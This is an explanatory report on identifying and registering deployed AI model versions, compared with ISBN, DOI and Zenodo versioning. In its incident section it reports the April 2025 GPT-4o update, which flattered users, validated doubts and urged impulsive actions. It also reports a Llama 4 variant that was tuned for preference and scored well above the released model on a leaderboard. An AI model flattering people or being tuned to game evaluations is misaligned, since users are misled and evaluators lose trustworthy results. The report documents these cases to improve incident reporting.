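# Unique identifiers and registries for deployed AI model versions

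## What a model version is and what an identifier has to do

A unique identifier for an AI model version is a string of characters that refers to exactly one version of a model. Publishers, medical device makers and software companies already use such identifiers, but AI models mostly go by product names. A company can change the model it sells under a given name, and when it publishes a model's files for anyone to download, other people alter them and publish their own copies. Whether the most capable general-purpose models ("frontier models") and the copies made from them need registered identifiers depends first on what counts as a version.

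### What runs when someone uses a model

A language model consists of weights, which are numbers learned in training, and an architecture, which specifies the calculations that use them. Once training stops, the developer can save the weights as files. A model version is one fixed set of weights that someone has released or served to users.

Users always reach a model's weights through other software and settings. Suppose someone asks a chatbot about the dose of a drug. A router, a program that distributes requests, may choose which of several models will answer. The provider's software puts a system prompt (standing instructions that the user normally does not see) before the question and may add documents from a search. The model then computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the sampling settings determine how the software picks among them. The model may also use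 tools such as a calculator, and a filter may block the answer at the end. All of this, along with the numerical precision at which the provider runs the weights, makes up the serving configuration.

*The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) points out that filters can rewrite answers or trigger new attempts, so a deployed system can behave quite differently from the same model tested alone. The program that runs the calculations on graphics chips can also alter the numerical results. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), a survey of nine model providers and seven companies that host models, sorts changes into three layers. Further training changes the model layer. A new system prompt, filter or routing rule changes the system layer. The surface layer covers differences between a provider's chatbot and its API, the interface through which other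 companies' software sends requests to the model.

Providers tend to promise only that a model's weights will stay fixed. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, a page for developers building on its Claude models, says that the weights behind an ID will not change but warns that the router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around them can. The page also says that Anthropic does not update "the weights or configuration" of an existing ID, but it does not define configuration. Given the warning, the safe reading is that the ID fixes the weights and only part of the system around them.

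### Snapshots and aliases

A snapshot is a version that a provider says it will keep fixed, usually under a name with a date in it. An alias is a name that the provider can point to a different version at any time. Google, for example, changes the model behind its alias gemini-flash-latest with every new release, after giving two weeks' notice by email. OpenAI's chat-latest follows the model in ChatGPT, and OpenAI's *Changelog* lists updates to it on August 6, October 7 and November 24, 2026.

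Nobody can tell a snapshot from an alias by the string alone. The name claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the newest dated snapshot of that model, while claude-sonnet-4-6 is itself a snapshot, because Anthropic dropped dates from its IDs with the 4.6 generation. OpenAI's reference page *GPT-6 Astra* lists a single undated name, gpt-6-astra, three times under "snapshots and aliases". Google promises that its stable models "usually don't change".

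Some names also cover part of the serving configuration. In November 2026 OpenAI released gpt-6.2-astra-healthcare, which pairs an existing model with a harness (surrounding software) for clinical questions and a dedicated index of medical sources for web searches. As OpenAI describes it, the configuration distinguishes this product from plain gpt-6.2-astra.

### Derivatives and instances

A derivative is a model that someone has made from another model. The common methods leave very different traces.

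- Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a smaller, more specialised set of data. Full fine-tuning produces a complete new set of weights.
- Adapters are a cheaper kind of fine-tuning. The maker leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on file, which works reliably only with the exact version it was trained on.
- Merging combines the weights of two or more models, for instance by averaging them, without any new training. The result has several parents.
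- Quantising stores the weights at lower numerical precision, which makes the model cheaper to run and can cost it some accuracy.
- Distilling trains a "student" model, usually a smaller one, to imitate the outputs of a "teacher". The student may contain none of the teacher's weights.

Quantising a model can be seen as creating a new model or as changing a setting. If a hobbyist compresses a model this way and publishes the file, the file is plainly a derivative, but if a hosting company does the same on its own servers, customers may still see the old name. Of the seven hosts that Abraham and Bucknall examined, only Together AI disclosed the precision at which it ran each model.

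A file of weights does not have to record which models it was derived from. Researchers are therefore developing ways to infer this from the models themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the typical example of determining whether one model is a fine-tuned or distilled version of another.

An instance, the level below a version, is one running session or agent. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposed identifiers for instances, each of which is roughly one user's chat session. Instances of the same version can behave differently because their users gave them different instructions or because an attacker hijacked one of them. The proposed scheme can link an incident to a single instance, to a dated version of a system or to all its versions. An investigator looking into one conversation needs to identify the instance, but an instance identifier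 helps someone decide whether to withdraw a model only if it also shows which version was running.

### Identifier, registry and provenance record

An identifier can be a label that somebody assigns, such as a name or a serial number, or a string that a program computes from the thing itself. A hash is of the second kind, computed from a file, and it changes if any bit of the file changes. Azarang (2026), in *From Traceability to Justifiability*, notes that labels can drift because people maintain them by convention, so a label can stay the same while the thing changes, which cannot happen with a hash. But comparing two hashes doesn't show whether the files are nearly identical.

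A registry is a maintained record that issues or lists identifiers and links each one to information about the thing it names. A provenance record states what a version was made from, who made it and how. *PROV DM*, a standard from the web standards body W3C, similarly defines provenance as a record of the people, institutions, entities and activities involved in producing something.

A model can have an identifier without a record of how it was made, and it can have both without customers being able to verify which version is running. Suppose a small firm fine-tunes an open model and uploads it as contract-helper-2. The model now has an identifier, at least on that site, but nobody has recorded anything about it. A month later the firm creates a provenance record listing the parent model and the training data, and enters the model's name and test scores in a registry. It then offers the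 model through a website that labels each answer contract-helper-2. Customers cannot tell whether the servers are running the registered weights, a newer set or a quantised copy.

Abraham and Bucknall looked for a documented way for outsiders to check that the version a service runs is the one in its published safety evaluation, and found none at the nine large providers. The model name returned with an answer is the provider's own claim. Engineers who run models themselves know that such a name does little to identify the version. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a report on further training of the Chinese DeepSeek-V4 models, describes using the served name as the address of an entry point and keeping the authoritative identity in a manifest, a descriptive file stored with the weights.

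A matching hash confirms that a file is the registered one, but not that its maker trained it as described. With ordinary software, an independent party can often rebuild a program from its source code and compare hashes. Cesarano and Monperrus explain that this fails for training because the order in which chips finish their work and the rounding of numbers vary from run to run. These differences compound over millions of steps, so the same procedure run twice gives different weights. Quantising, by contrast, can be done deterministically, in which case anyone with the parent file and the settings can repeat it and compare the results.

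"Registry" has two meanings in AI. The first is "model registry" software, which engineering teams use to keep track of their own work. In MLflow, an open-source example, the first model that a team registers under a name becomes version 1 and the next becomes version 2. The team can move an alias such as "champion" to whichever version should serve customers, and each version links back to the training run or code that produced it. These registries often work well, but "version 2" doesn't identify a model outside the organisation that keeps the registry. The second meaning is a government registry, a central database to which developers would have to report certain models. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes one for frontier models, partly so that officials can match incidents to models.

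### What has to attach to a version

Three sorts of information need a version to attach to: incidents, evaluations and legal duties. The following cases are invented.

A pharmacist reports that a chatbot recommended ten times the safe dose of a drug on March 3. The provider had switched to a new model on March 2 and changed a filter on March 4. Until investigators know which model version and filter were in use, they cannot tell whether the fault is still present. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says more generally that knowing which model was involved in a harm can inform the response.

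A laboratory tests a model and finds that it reliably refuses to help with a dangerous chemistry task. A university then installs a quantised copy from a download site and cites the laboratory's result. The result is evidence about the copy only if someone can show that the copy was made from the version the laboratory tested. Even then, someone has to judge whether quantisation could have weakened the refusals.

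A law requires the developer of a model to keep the model's technical documentation current. A start-up fine-tunes the model and sells it under a new name. An inspector who finds the start-up's product in use must determine which model it is based on and how much the start-up changed that model before deciding which company is responsible for the documentation.

### Four tests for an identifier scheme

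Granularity is how large a change must be before a new identifier is required. A hash of the weights changes if any bit of them changes, but not when the system prompt does. Product names stay the same through almost any change. Many of the hard cases fall between these two. For example, on September 25, 2026, OpenAI fixed a fault in the way GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna encoded images. It kept the names but recommended that customers who use image inputs rerun their evaluations, which implies that the change was large enough to put old test results in doubt.

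One answer is to hash everything that affects behaviour: model version, instructions, tools and settings. Azarang surveyed the documentation of 47 platforms for delivering software and AI systems and found none that records such a hash by default, though 16 of the 27 built for models and agents assign version numbers to all or most of these components. Some settings are supposed to differ between test and live environments, so somebody has to decide in advance which differences count. Abraham and Bucknall would use several thresholds. A large shift in capability would call for a new evaluation, a measurable drift in behaviour would call for updated documentation, and a changed component would call for a logged notice. They offer their numbers only as illustrations, and nobody has yet settled what the thresholds should be.

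An identifier passes the binding test if there is evidence that it correctly identifies the model it comes with. A user can easily check a downloaded file by computing its hash, but a user of a hosted model has no file to check. Chan and colleagues describe three attacks on an identifier: altering it in transit, forging one in somebody else's name, and attaching a genuine one to the wrong system. Encryption deals with the first and digital signatures with the second. Chan and colleagues suggest that existing standards for tying a claim to a piece of content could help with the third. But they list trust in the identifier's author as a separate condition, and a signature does not help if the provider is mistaken or lying about what its servers are running. Asking the model for its name and version is also unreliable, because a developer can train a model to state them, but a fine-tuned copy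 may still give the parent's name.

Derivation is the link between a parent model and a model made from it. If researchers find a dangerous flaw in a model, its users need to find the derivatives that may have inherited it, and someone who finds the flaw in a derivative needs to trace it back to the source. Hugging Face, a site where developers publish open models, has a field for recording this link. According to its *Hub documentation*, an uploader can name one or more base models, and the site classes the relation as adapter, merge, quantised or fine-tuned, with no category for distillation. The field identifies the parent by its name on the site, which is a weaker reference than a hash of the parent's weights.

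The last test is use, meaning whether the people who file reports record the identifier. A scheme can do well on the other three tests and still fail this one if the identifier appears only in technical documentation or in data that passes between programs. Abraham and Bucknall found that none of the seven providers with both a chatbot and an API discloses which dated snapshot its chatbot runs. A member of the public who wants to report a harmful answer therefore can't write anything more exact than "GPT-5" on the form.

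## Incidents and evaluations that could not be tied to a version

A vague model name does the most harm when the model changes while people are using it. This happened in four well-documented events between April 2025 and April 2026, two of which involved no change to the weights.

### New weights under the name GPT-4o

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI replaced the version of GPT-4o that ran in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

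OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on May 2, gives a fuller account. The company spent the weekend studying user feedback and its own monitoring, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The model was called GPT-4o throughout, so someone who complained about an answer from that Monday could not tell whether it came from the new weights with a corrective prompt or from the old weights.

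GPT-4o had changed silently before. OpenAI had released five major updates to the model in ChatGPT since May 2024, each with new post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model answers. By spring 2025 the name had therefore referred to at least six sets of weights. OpenAI publicly documents its safety testing for "big new launches", but it had expected this update to be subtle. It did not announce the change proactively, and later conceded that its release notes had said too little. Anyone relying on a published evaluation of GPT-4o would have struggled to tell whether it still applied.

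A dated identifier beside each answer would have fixed part of this. A doctor with a worrying transcript could have said which version produced it and checked whether that version was still in service. But an identifier for the weights would not separate answers given before Sunday night's prompt change from those given after it, and it would not let an outsider repeat the conversation once OpenAI had withdrawn the version. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) had already described both difficulties for models that companies run on their own servers, where users cannot see the version and nobody can reproduce a problem after it is fixed.

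A better version label would not have changed OpenAI's decision to launch, because the company knew exactly which version it was testing. Its automated evaluations looked good, as did a trial with a small number of users, but its launch process had no evaluation for sycophancy. The company launched the model even though some expert testers had said that it "felt" slightly off.

### Two models called Llama 4 Maverick

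Earlier the same month, Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download. In its announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, Meta promoted the model partly with a score of 1417 on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Meta attributed the score to "an experimental chat version".

*Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental ranked second on LMArena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It was not the version that people could download. After questions from the community, LMArena published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons behind the ranking and said Meta had not made clear enough that it had tuned the model to give answers people like. The Decoder (2025) found that the published answers were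 consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons.

LMArena then ranked the released model, Llama-4-Maverick-17B-128E-Instruct, 32nd, according to an April 11 social media post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. That put it below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of which had been out for some time. A drop of 30 places within days is far too large to be the ordinary movement that occurs as votes come in, since the site used the same method for both rankings. However, a social media post is a weak source for the exact rank.

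Unlike the versions of GPT-4o, these two models had different names from the start, so a careful reader could have noticed the mismatch. The names did not show how the experimental model was related to the released one, or how much of its score would carry over. A provenance record would have documented the relationship, but measuring how much of the score carried over required testing the released model.

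A rule defining when an entered model matches the released one would have helped more than another naming scheme. LMArena could have required a hash of the public weights from any company entering an open model, which would have exposed the mismatch before voting began. Companies would still need a way to enter unreleased models, which have no public file to compare, but the leaderboard could at least avoid listing their scores under the released product's name. No leaderboard can ensure that readers notice the word "experimental" in a launch announcement. LMArena tightened its policies after the episode.

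### The same weights with worse answers

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to report that answers had become worse. Some suspected that Anthropic had quietly quantised the models to save money. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's running record of the incident, listed two bugs on September 9. One had affected Claude Sonnet 4 since August 5, and the other had affected Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 3.5 since August 26. Three days later, Anthropic added Claude Opus 3 to the models affected by the second bug.

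By September 17, 2025, when Anthropic published *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, the count of bugs had risen to three. A router was sending some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. A misconfiguration on other servers occasionally put out-of-place characters into answers, such as Thai script in a reply to an English question. The third bug, in a compiler that turns the model's calculations into instructions for a chip, sometimes made the software discard the most probable next piece of text.

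The routing fault affected about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4 when it began on August 5, and 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. These figures understate how many people were affected. About 30% of the users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server during the period. The router also tended to send a user's follow-up messages to the same place, so one programmer could have a run of bad answers while a colleague using the same model noticed nothing.

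None of this involved new weights. Customers who had chosen a dated snapshot were no safer than those who used an alias, and bad answers came back with the same model name as good ones. Anthropic said that it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load, but customers could not verify this. Outsiders can sometimes use statistical tests to detect that a model's answers have changed, but the tests do not show why.

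A version identifier would have helped here mainly by ruling out possible causes. If customers could have verified that the weights were the registered ones, at the registered precision, they could have dropped the quantisation theory and looked at the serving software. To find the fault, they would have needed a record that only Anthropic could have supplied, showing which type of server and which compiled program had handled each request.

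A similar episode followed in spring 2026, this time in the product around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three changes in Claude Code and two related products:

| Dates in 2026 | What Anthropic changed | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| March 4 to April 7 | Lowered the default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model works on a problem before answering, from high to medium | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
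| March 26 to April 10 | Introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning from sessions that had once been idle for over an hour | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| April 16 to April 20 | Added a system prompt instruction to keep answers short | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

The model names stayed the same, and the API was unaffected. An independent laboratory that tested Opus 4.6 through the API in late March would have found nothing wrong, even though Claude Code was affected.

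The April 16 system prompt change was especially hard to detect from outside Anthropic because it coincided with the release of a new model, Opus 4.7. A user who switched models that day could easily have blamed the new weights for an effect of the new instruction. Several weeks of earlier tests had shown no regression. Anthropic later separated the two effects by removing lines from the system prompt one at a time and running a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which suggested that the prompt was the cause.

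Anthropic had trouble identifying configurations even internally. Many staff used builds of Claude Code that differed from the public one, and two unrelated experiments made the deletion bug hard to reproduce. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week. Anthropic has since promised that more of its staff will use the exact public build.

Claude Code has its own version numbers, and these turned out to be the useful identifiers. Anthropic fixed the deletion bug in version 2.1.101 and had resolved all three problems by version 2.1.116. A bug report that gave both the model and the Claude Code version would have narrowed the search considerably. It would still have needed to include the reasoning effort setting, because users could change it.

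Users noticed the faults first in both of Anthropic's cases, and the company credits their reports with helping to find them. In 2026 it singled out people who had sent feedback from inside the product or posted specific, reproducible examples. This supports better identifiers, but it also shows that a good description of the problem can be more useful than a precise label.

### What incident forms ask for

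If these users had turned to a public reporting scheme, most forms would not have collected enough information. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, run by developers, security bodies and public databases, and consulted 49 experts at 32 organisations. Developers told them that to fix a flaw, they need to know the model, its version, the channel through which the user accessed it, and the user's location. Most of the systems collect only the model name or leave the other details to a free-text box.

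The team built its own form, also called FLARE-AI, which can send one report to several organisations. The paper includes a sample report, which is only an illustration but was written by people who knew better than most what developers need. It shows that including a version field doesn't ensure that a report identifies the version. The field contains "GPT-3.5-Turbo", a name that OpenAI used for several dated snapshots. The product field lists ChatGPT, the API and OpenAI's testing page together, so it doesn't identify the channel either. The description gives results for two other models, ada and babbage.

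The surveyed forms range from 7 fields to 53. Security researchers warned that long forms with many compulsory questions would discourage reports, and they wanted an "unknown" option for details such as the exact system. Longpre and colleagues settled on six required fields and made the rest optional.

The session identifier, an optional field, may solve the problem when a user cannot name the version. The user can often copy a link to the conversation, and the provider can check its logs to see which version was running. Several developers asked for a way to generate such links automatically. The links work well if the provider is investigating, keeps adequate logs and wants to find the fault. A regulator or the operator of a public database cannot identify the version from the link unless the provider cooperates.

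For security incidents there is a more demanding scheme. Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, interviewed twelve practitioners and drew up a list of things that a report should contain. The European standards body ETSI later chose the list as the basis for a reporting standard. Four of its fields bear on versions:

| Field | What the reporter enters | Example given |
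|---|---|---|
| Model version | The identifier in the model's documentation | Llama3.2:1B |
| Model specification | The most precise information available, such as the weights or a link to them | A web address |
| Supply chain: model weights | Any existing model that the weights come from, and how someone adapted it | Llama3.2:1B, fine-tuned on a named dataset |
| System prompt | The full prompt in use when the incident occurred | An instruction to be polite and not to invent facts |

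The scheme covers the parent model and part of the serving configuration as well as the version. FLARE-AI, by contrast, does not yet cover flaws that spread through fine-tuning, which it leaves for future work. The example for the version field, Llama 3.2 1B, is again not specific enough for the field's purpose, because Meta released that model in both a base version and one trained to follow instructions. A link to the exact weights would show which one the report concerns.

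About a quarter of the practitioners asked for the exact version and another quarter for a detailed specification such as the weights. Only one asked for the system prompt, although a system prompt caused one of the Claude Code faults in 2026 and OpenAI used another to limit the effects of the GPT-4o update. Early readers of the list of fields complained that it was bureaucratic and that it asked for things a reporter would not know or a company would not want to share. Bieringer and colleagues accept that some users will need a shorter form, and they have not decided which fields should be compulsory. The scheme does not yet cover AI agents.

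The AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near harms, began with the problem of how to cite incidents. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) gave each incident an identifier made up of the numbering authority, an incident number and a variant number. A variant is a further event with the same causes, similar harms and the same "intelligent systems" as a known incident, but the design has no matching identifier for the systems. An editor who received two reports about GPT-4o, one from before April 24, 2025 and one from April 25, would have to decide from the name alone whether they concerned the same system.

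Bieringer and colleagues counted more than 1,500 entries in the database in July 2026, and more than 16,600 in a monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation. Adding a version field to such a database would probably not achieve much by itself, because most collections of this kind rely on news articles. A journalist who writes about a ChatGPT conversation usually knows the product and sometimes the model family, but not the version, so an editor cannot recover it from the article. Legal duties to report incidents should bring in more first-hand accounts from companies that know the version.

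The number of forms that ask for a version does not show how often reporters supply one. Longpre and colleagues compared the forms but did not count completed reports. Bieringer and colleagues applied their list to real cases, first to 16 incidents and then to five more that three of them coded separately. Overlap between the coders averaged 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1, so people with the same case file enter broadly similar information, but this does not show how many of the files named a version.

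### The proposed SAFE exchange

On August 4, 2026, the Open Secure AI Alliance published a draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which would get its information from the organisations involved, and invited comments. The alliance has more than 120 members, including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026).

The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes an exchange to which members would confidentially report AI security incidents and near misses. The exchange would notify affected organisations, look for recurring failures and publish advice. Its reviews would cover models, safeguards, tools, runtime environments, monitoring, human operations and supply chains. This list includes nearly everything that went wrong at OpenAI and Anthropic, although a flattering chatbot or a misleading leaderboard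 entry would probably not count as a security incident.

Cybersecurity Dive reports that the draft would give members 72 hours to tell customers about a credible exposure of their data, four business days to report an incident to the exchange and 30 days to publish a preliminary report. These deadlines leave little time to reconstruct what was running, so members would have to rely largely on the records they routinely keep. The draft names nine categories of evidence that members must preserve. According to TinyFish (2026), a commentary on the proposal, these include prompts, execution traces (step-by-step records of what an agent did), tool calls, agent identities, permissions and human approvals.

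Evidence of this kind would let an investigator reconstruct what one agent instance did in one company's systems. To warn other companies, the exchange would also need the model version and, for a fine-tuned model, its parent model.

Confidentiality could make it harder to tie an incident to a model version. SAFE lists the removal of identifying details as a design principle, and the Linux Foundation cites NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation safety as an example to follow. An identifier for a widely used model reveals little about who reported an incident, but one for a company's private fine-tune could reveal the company. The exchange could publish the parent model's identifier and withhold the derivative's, but the parent might then be blamed for a flaw that the fine-tuning introduced.

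Members would also need a reason to report. The US aviation regulator waives fines for many inadvertent violations that people report to NASA's system within ten days. SAFE offers no comparable legal protection, as TinyFish points out, and companies would take part voluntarily.

Some incidents will involve models that the public has never heard of. Mboizi (2026), in *Open Secure AI Alliance Proposes SAFE Framework for AI Security Incidents*, reports that one of the events leading up to the proposal involved a model that OpenAI had not yet released. A registry that issued identifiers only at release would have had no entry for it.

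## Books and papers: ISBN, DOI and retraction notices

Publishers assign a book an International Standard Book Number (ISBN) before they release it and report the number to a national agency, along with the title, format and planned publication date. According to the International ISBN Agency's *ISBN Users' Manual* (2017), the idea of an international numbering system came up at a book trade conference in Berlin in November 1966, when European publishers and distributors were considering using computers to process orders and manage stock. The British company J. Whitaker & Sons introduced book numbers the next year. The ISBN became an international standard in 1970, and more than 160 countries now use it.

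### How a book gets its number

The International ISBN Agency allots ranges of numbers to national and regional agencies. A national agency gives each publisher a block, and the publisher assigns numbers from the block to individual books. The manual's own ISBN, 978-92-95055-12-4, has five parts:

| Part | In the example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix | 978 | Marks the number as an ISBN within the worldwide barcode system |
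| Registration group | 92 | Usually stands for a country, region or language area |
| Registrant | 95055 | Identifies the publisher or imprint |
| Publication | 12 | Identifies one edition in one format |
| Check digit | 4 | Catches typing errors |

To find the check digit, a computer multiplies the first twelve digits alternately by 1 and 3 and adds the results. Here the total is 126, so the check digit is 4, which brings the total to 130, the next multiple of ten. A bookshop's computer can therefore reject most mistyped numbers, but it cannot detect a valid ISBN printed on the wrong book.

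A publisher must assign a new ISBN if it changes the title, the language or the text, apart from correcting misprints. A hardback and a paperback of the same book need different numbers. So do a PDF and an EPUB (a common e-book format), and even two e-books that differ only in whether the reader may print pages. A book keeps its number when it is reprinted or its price changes. *Publication Format, Reprints, Editions, etc*, from the US ISBN agency Bowker, suggests treating a book as a new edition if a change might lead customers to complain that it isn't the product they expected.

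These rules follow the manual's general principle that a version gets its own ISBN if anybody in the book trade has to tell it apart from the others. The size of the change matters less than whether a buyer or seller could be confused. For example, a new cover does not normally require a new number, but BIC's British trade guide, *New ISBN vs retaining original* (2024), notes that a new number can be useful when the old and new covers are on sale together. A publisher that moves an e-book to a newer version of EPUB needs a new ISBN only if both versions remain available or somebody has to distinguish them. When a customer can choose from a long list of printing and lending rights, the resulting e-book gets no ISBN of its own, because the seller is in effect making it to order.

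The agency also refuses ISBNs to websites, online databases and other publications that change frequently. This keeps the scheme manageable, but it excludes the publications where readers would have most trouble working out which version they had seen.

### A number for the work behind the editions

An ISBN identifies a particular format of a book, such as the hardback of *The Old Man and the Sea*, rather than the novel itself. If a publisher finds a dangerous mistake in the hardback of a medical handbook, the ISBN identifies that hardback exactly, but the compulsory part of its record has no field that links it to the paperback, the e-book or the translations.

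The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) tried to fill this gap with the International Standard Text Code (ISTC), meant to identify a text independently of its printed and electronic editions. ISO's *Information and documentation* (2009) describes how computer systems could use the code to bring together a text's editions and other texts derived from it. NISO's launch announcement, *International Organization for Standardization Formally Publishes International Standard Text Code* (2009), lists publishers, authors, rights organisations, libraries and search engines as intended users.

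The International Standard Text Code needed a central agency to issue codes and keep the register, and ISO (2004) began looking for one five years before it published the standard. The agency closed in 2017, according to the New York Public Library's cataloguing guide, *International Standard Text Code*, which now marks the code "Do Not Use". ISO's committee looked for a replacement and found none. By the time of the vote to withdraw the standard, recorded in ASIS&T's *Withdrawal ISO 21047, Information and documentation* (2021), nobody could register a new code or look up an existing one.

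The most likely reason no organisation wanted to take over the ISTC is that nobody needed one to sell a book, though this is an inference. Bookshops need ISBNs for their electronic tills, most orders use them, and publishers use them to compare sales of different editions. In some countries, authors also depend on ISBNs to get paid when libraries lend their books. The ISTC would have been most useful to people managing rights or organising catalogues, but publishers, who could manage without it, would probably have had to do much of the work of registering texts. The ISBN is also less vulnerable to the loss of one agency, since the number is on the book and in many separate trade databases.

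Commercial need also helps to explain why some books have no ISBN. The International ISBN Agency accepts that publishers may not need ISBNs for e-books in a retailer's own format, such as Amazon's Kindle, if that retailer is the only seller and does not ask for them. The same goes for a self-published book available on a single platform. Sales figures compiled by ISBN omit these books, so it is hard to tell how many there are.

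Some self-published authors get an ISBN from the company that helps them publish, and trade databases are then likely to list that company as the publisher. The ISBN correctly identifies the book, but anyone who uses it to find the person responsible for the contents may contact the company instead of the author.

### How a DOI leads to a paper

Scholarly publishers use Digital Object Identifiers (DOIs), which, unlike an ordinary ISBN, also work as links. Clicking one sends a request to doi.org. The server there looks up the web address currently listed in the DOI's record and redirects the reader's browser to it (International DOI Foundation, *Resolution*, 2017). If a publisher moves its papers to a new website, it updates the addresses in the records so that links in other people's papers continue to work.

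All this depends on the publisher keeping its records up to date, since nobody else may change them without its permission. Crossref, a non-profit that registers DOIs for scholarly publishers, makes each member solely responsible for the accuracy of its records and for keeping the linked pages working. Under Crossref's *Terms of Membership* (2025), these duties continue after a publisher leaves. If a publisher permanently stops maintaining a paper, Crossref may redirect the DOI to an archive or to a "Defunct DOI" page.

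Redirecting the DOI to an archive works only if the archive has a copy. Martin Eve, a researcher at Crossref, examined about 7.5 million works with DOIs and found no evidence that anyone was preserving about 2 million of them, according to the Digital Preservation Coalition's *Landmark report shows scholarly content at risk*.

Klein and Balakireva (2020), in *On the Persistence of Persistent Identifiers of the Scholarly Web*, tested how reliably DOI links work. They picked 10,000 DOIs at random from more than 93 million and requested each one in four ways, first from a rented cloud computer and then from inside Los Alamos National Laboratory, whose network gives access to the laboratory's journal subscriptions. The table shows the share of DOIs for which the final server reported success.

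| Type of request | From the cloud | From the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Technical headers only, without the page | 75.4% | 70.6% |
| Simple request for the page | 53.1% | 76.1% |
| Request with cookies and other details that a browser sends | 70.7% | 80.3% |
| Chrome browser under a program's control | 87.8% | 90.2% |
| Success with all four | 48.3% | 66.9% |

Klein and Balakireva regard the inconsistency as a serious threat to trust in DOIs. But a DOI fails their strictest test if the publisher's server refuses any one of four types of request, even though a person using a browser would usually have reached the page. For comparison, they sent the same requests to 10,000 of the most popular addresses on the web, and 53.6% of those addresses responded successfully to all four.

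A later experiment supports the more favourable reading. Eve (2024), in *What do we know about DOIs*, tried 5,000 DOIs and found that only 66% loaded for a simple script, but 97% loaded in a visible browser window. Eve attributes the difference to publishers blocking automated visitors, which is a problem for anyone who wants to check many identifiers with a program.

A link can also load the wrong page, for instance because a publisher let its domain name lapse and an advertiser bought it. Eve's program found both the title and the DOI on only 31% of the pages. The true share of correct pages must be higher, because many of the DOIs led to PDF files, where a single line break can make a search miss the title. Still, the experiment shows that checking whether a link works is much easier than checking whether it leads to the right paper.

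DOI links also depend on doi.org. On March 17, 2026, a surge of traffic to the site disrupted DOIs for up to three and a half hours, as Crossref (2026) reported in its incident log.

### One DOI for the work and one for each version

Zenodo, a repository where researchers deposit data and software, has a solution to the problem that the ISTC failed to solve. Since May 2017, its users have been able to replace the files in a published record and cite either a particular version or the work as a whole. *Zenodo now supports DOI versioning!* (Nielsen, 2017) called this one of users' most requested features.

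When someone first publishes a record, Zenodo registers one DOI for that version and another for all versions together. Each later version gets its own DOI. Zenodo's help page *What is DOI versioning?* gives the example of a software package. Version 1.0 has the DOI 10.5281/zenodo.60943, version 1.1 has 10.5281/zenodo.800648, and 10.5281/zenodo.705645 stands for the package in general.

These strings don't show which version came first, or that they concern the same software. Zenodo deliberately leaves out version numbers because they may change, whereas a DOI must not, and because developers often release versions out of order, such as 2.0 followed by 1.2. Other repositories add endings such as ".v2" in various styles, which a program cannot reliably interpret. Zenodo instead records how versions are related in the data attached to each DOI, where other systems can read it.

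The DOI for the whole work leads to the latest version, as The Turing Way's *Citable versioning* explains, so it behaves like an alias for an AI model. Someone who follows it later may find different files from those the citing author used. OpenAIRE, one of the organisations behind Zenodo, therefore advises researchers to cite the specific version in most cases. Zenodo also uses the version's DOI in the citations it generates, so people who copy them get the more precise identifier even if they don't know the difference.

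Zenodo creates both DOIs automatically, which probably helped this scheme avoid the ISTC's failure. Researchers do not have to apply to a second agency or decide whether linking versions is worth the trouble. But the scheme covers only versions deposited in the same Zenodo record. If another researcher alters the files and publishes them elsewhere, Zenodo does not automatically add the altered copy to the list.

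### Retracted papers that scientists still cite

A journal retracts a paper when it decides the findings are unreliable, whether because of an honest mistake or fraud. The paper normally keeps its DOI, and the journal adds a notice to the paper's page. Because anyone can then tell exactly which paper was retracted, retractions show how well warnings reach readers when identification is not the problem.

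Hsiao and Schneider (2022), in *Continued use of retracted papers*, studied 7,813 retracted papers in PubMed, a database of biomedical research. They searched about two million open-access articles for sentences citing these papers and found 13,252 such citations in articles published after the calendar year of the retraction. To see how many acknowledged the retraction, they searched the surrounding text for words such as "retracted" and "withdrawn", looked for references to the retraction notice, and checked the matches by hand. They found that 722 of the citations (5.4%) came from articles that acknowledged the retraction.

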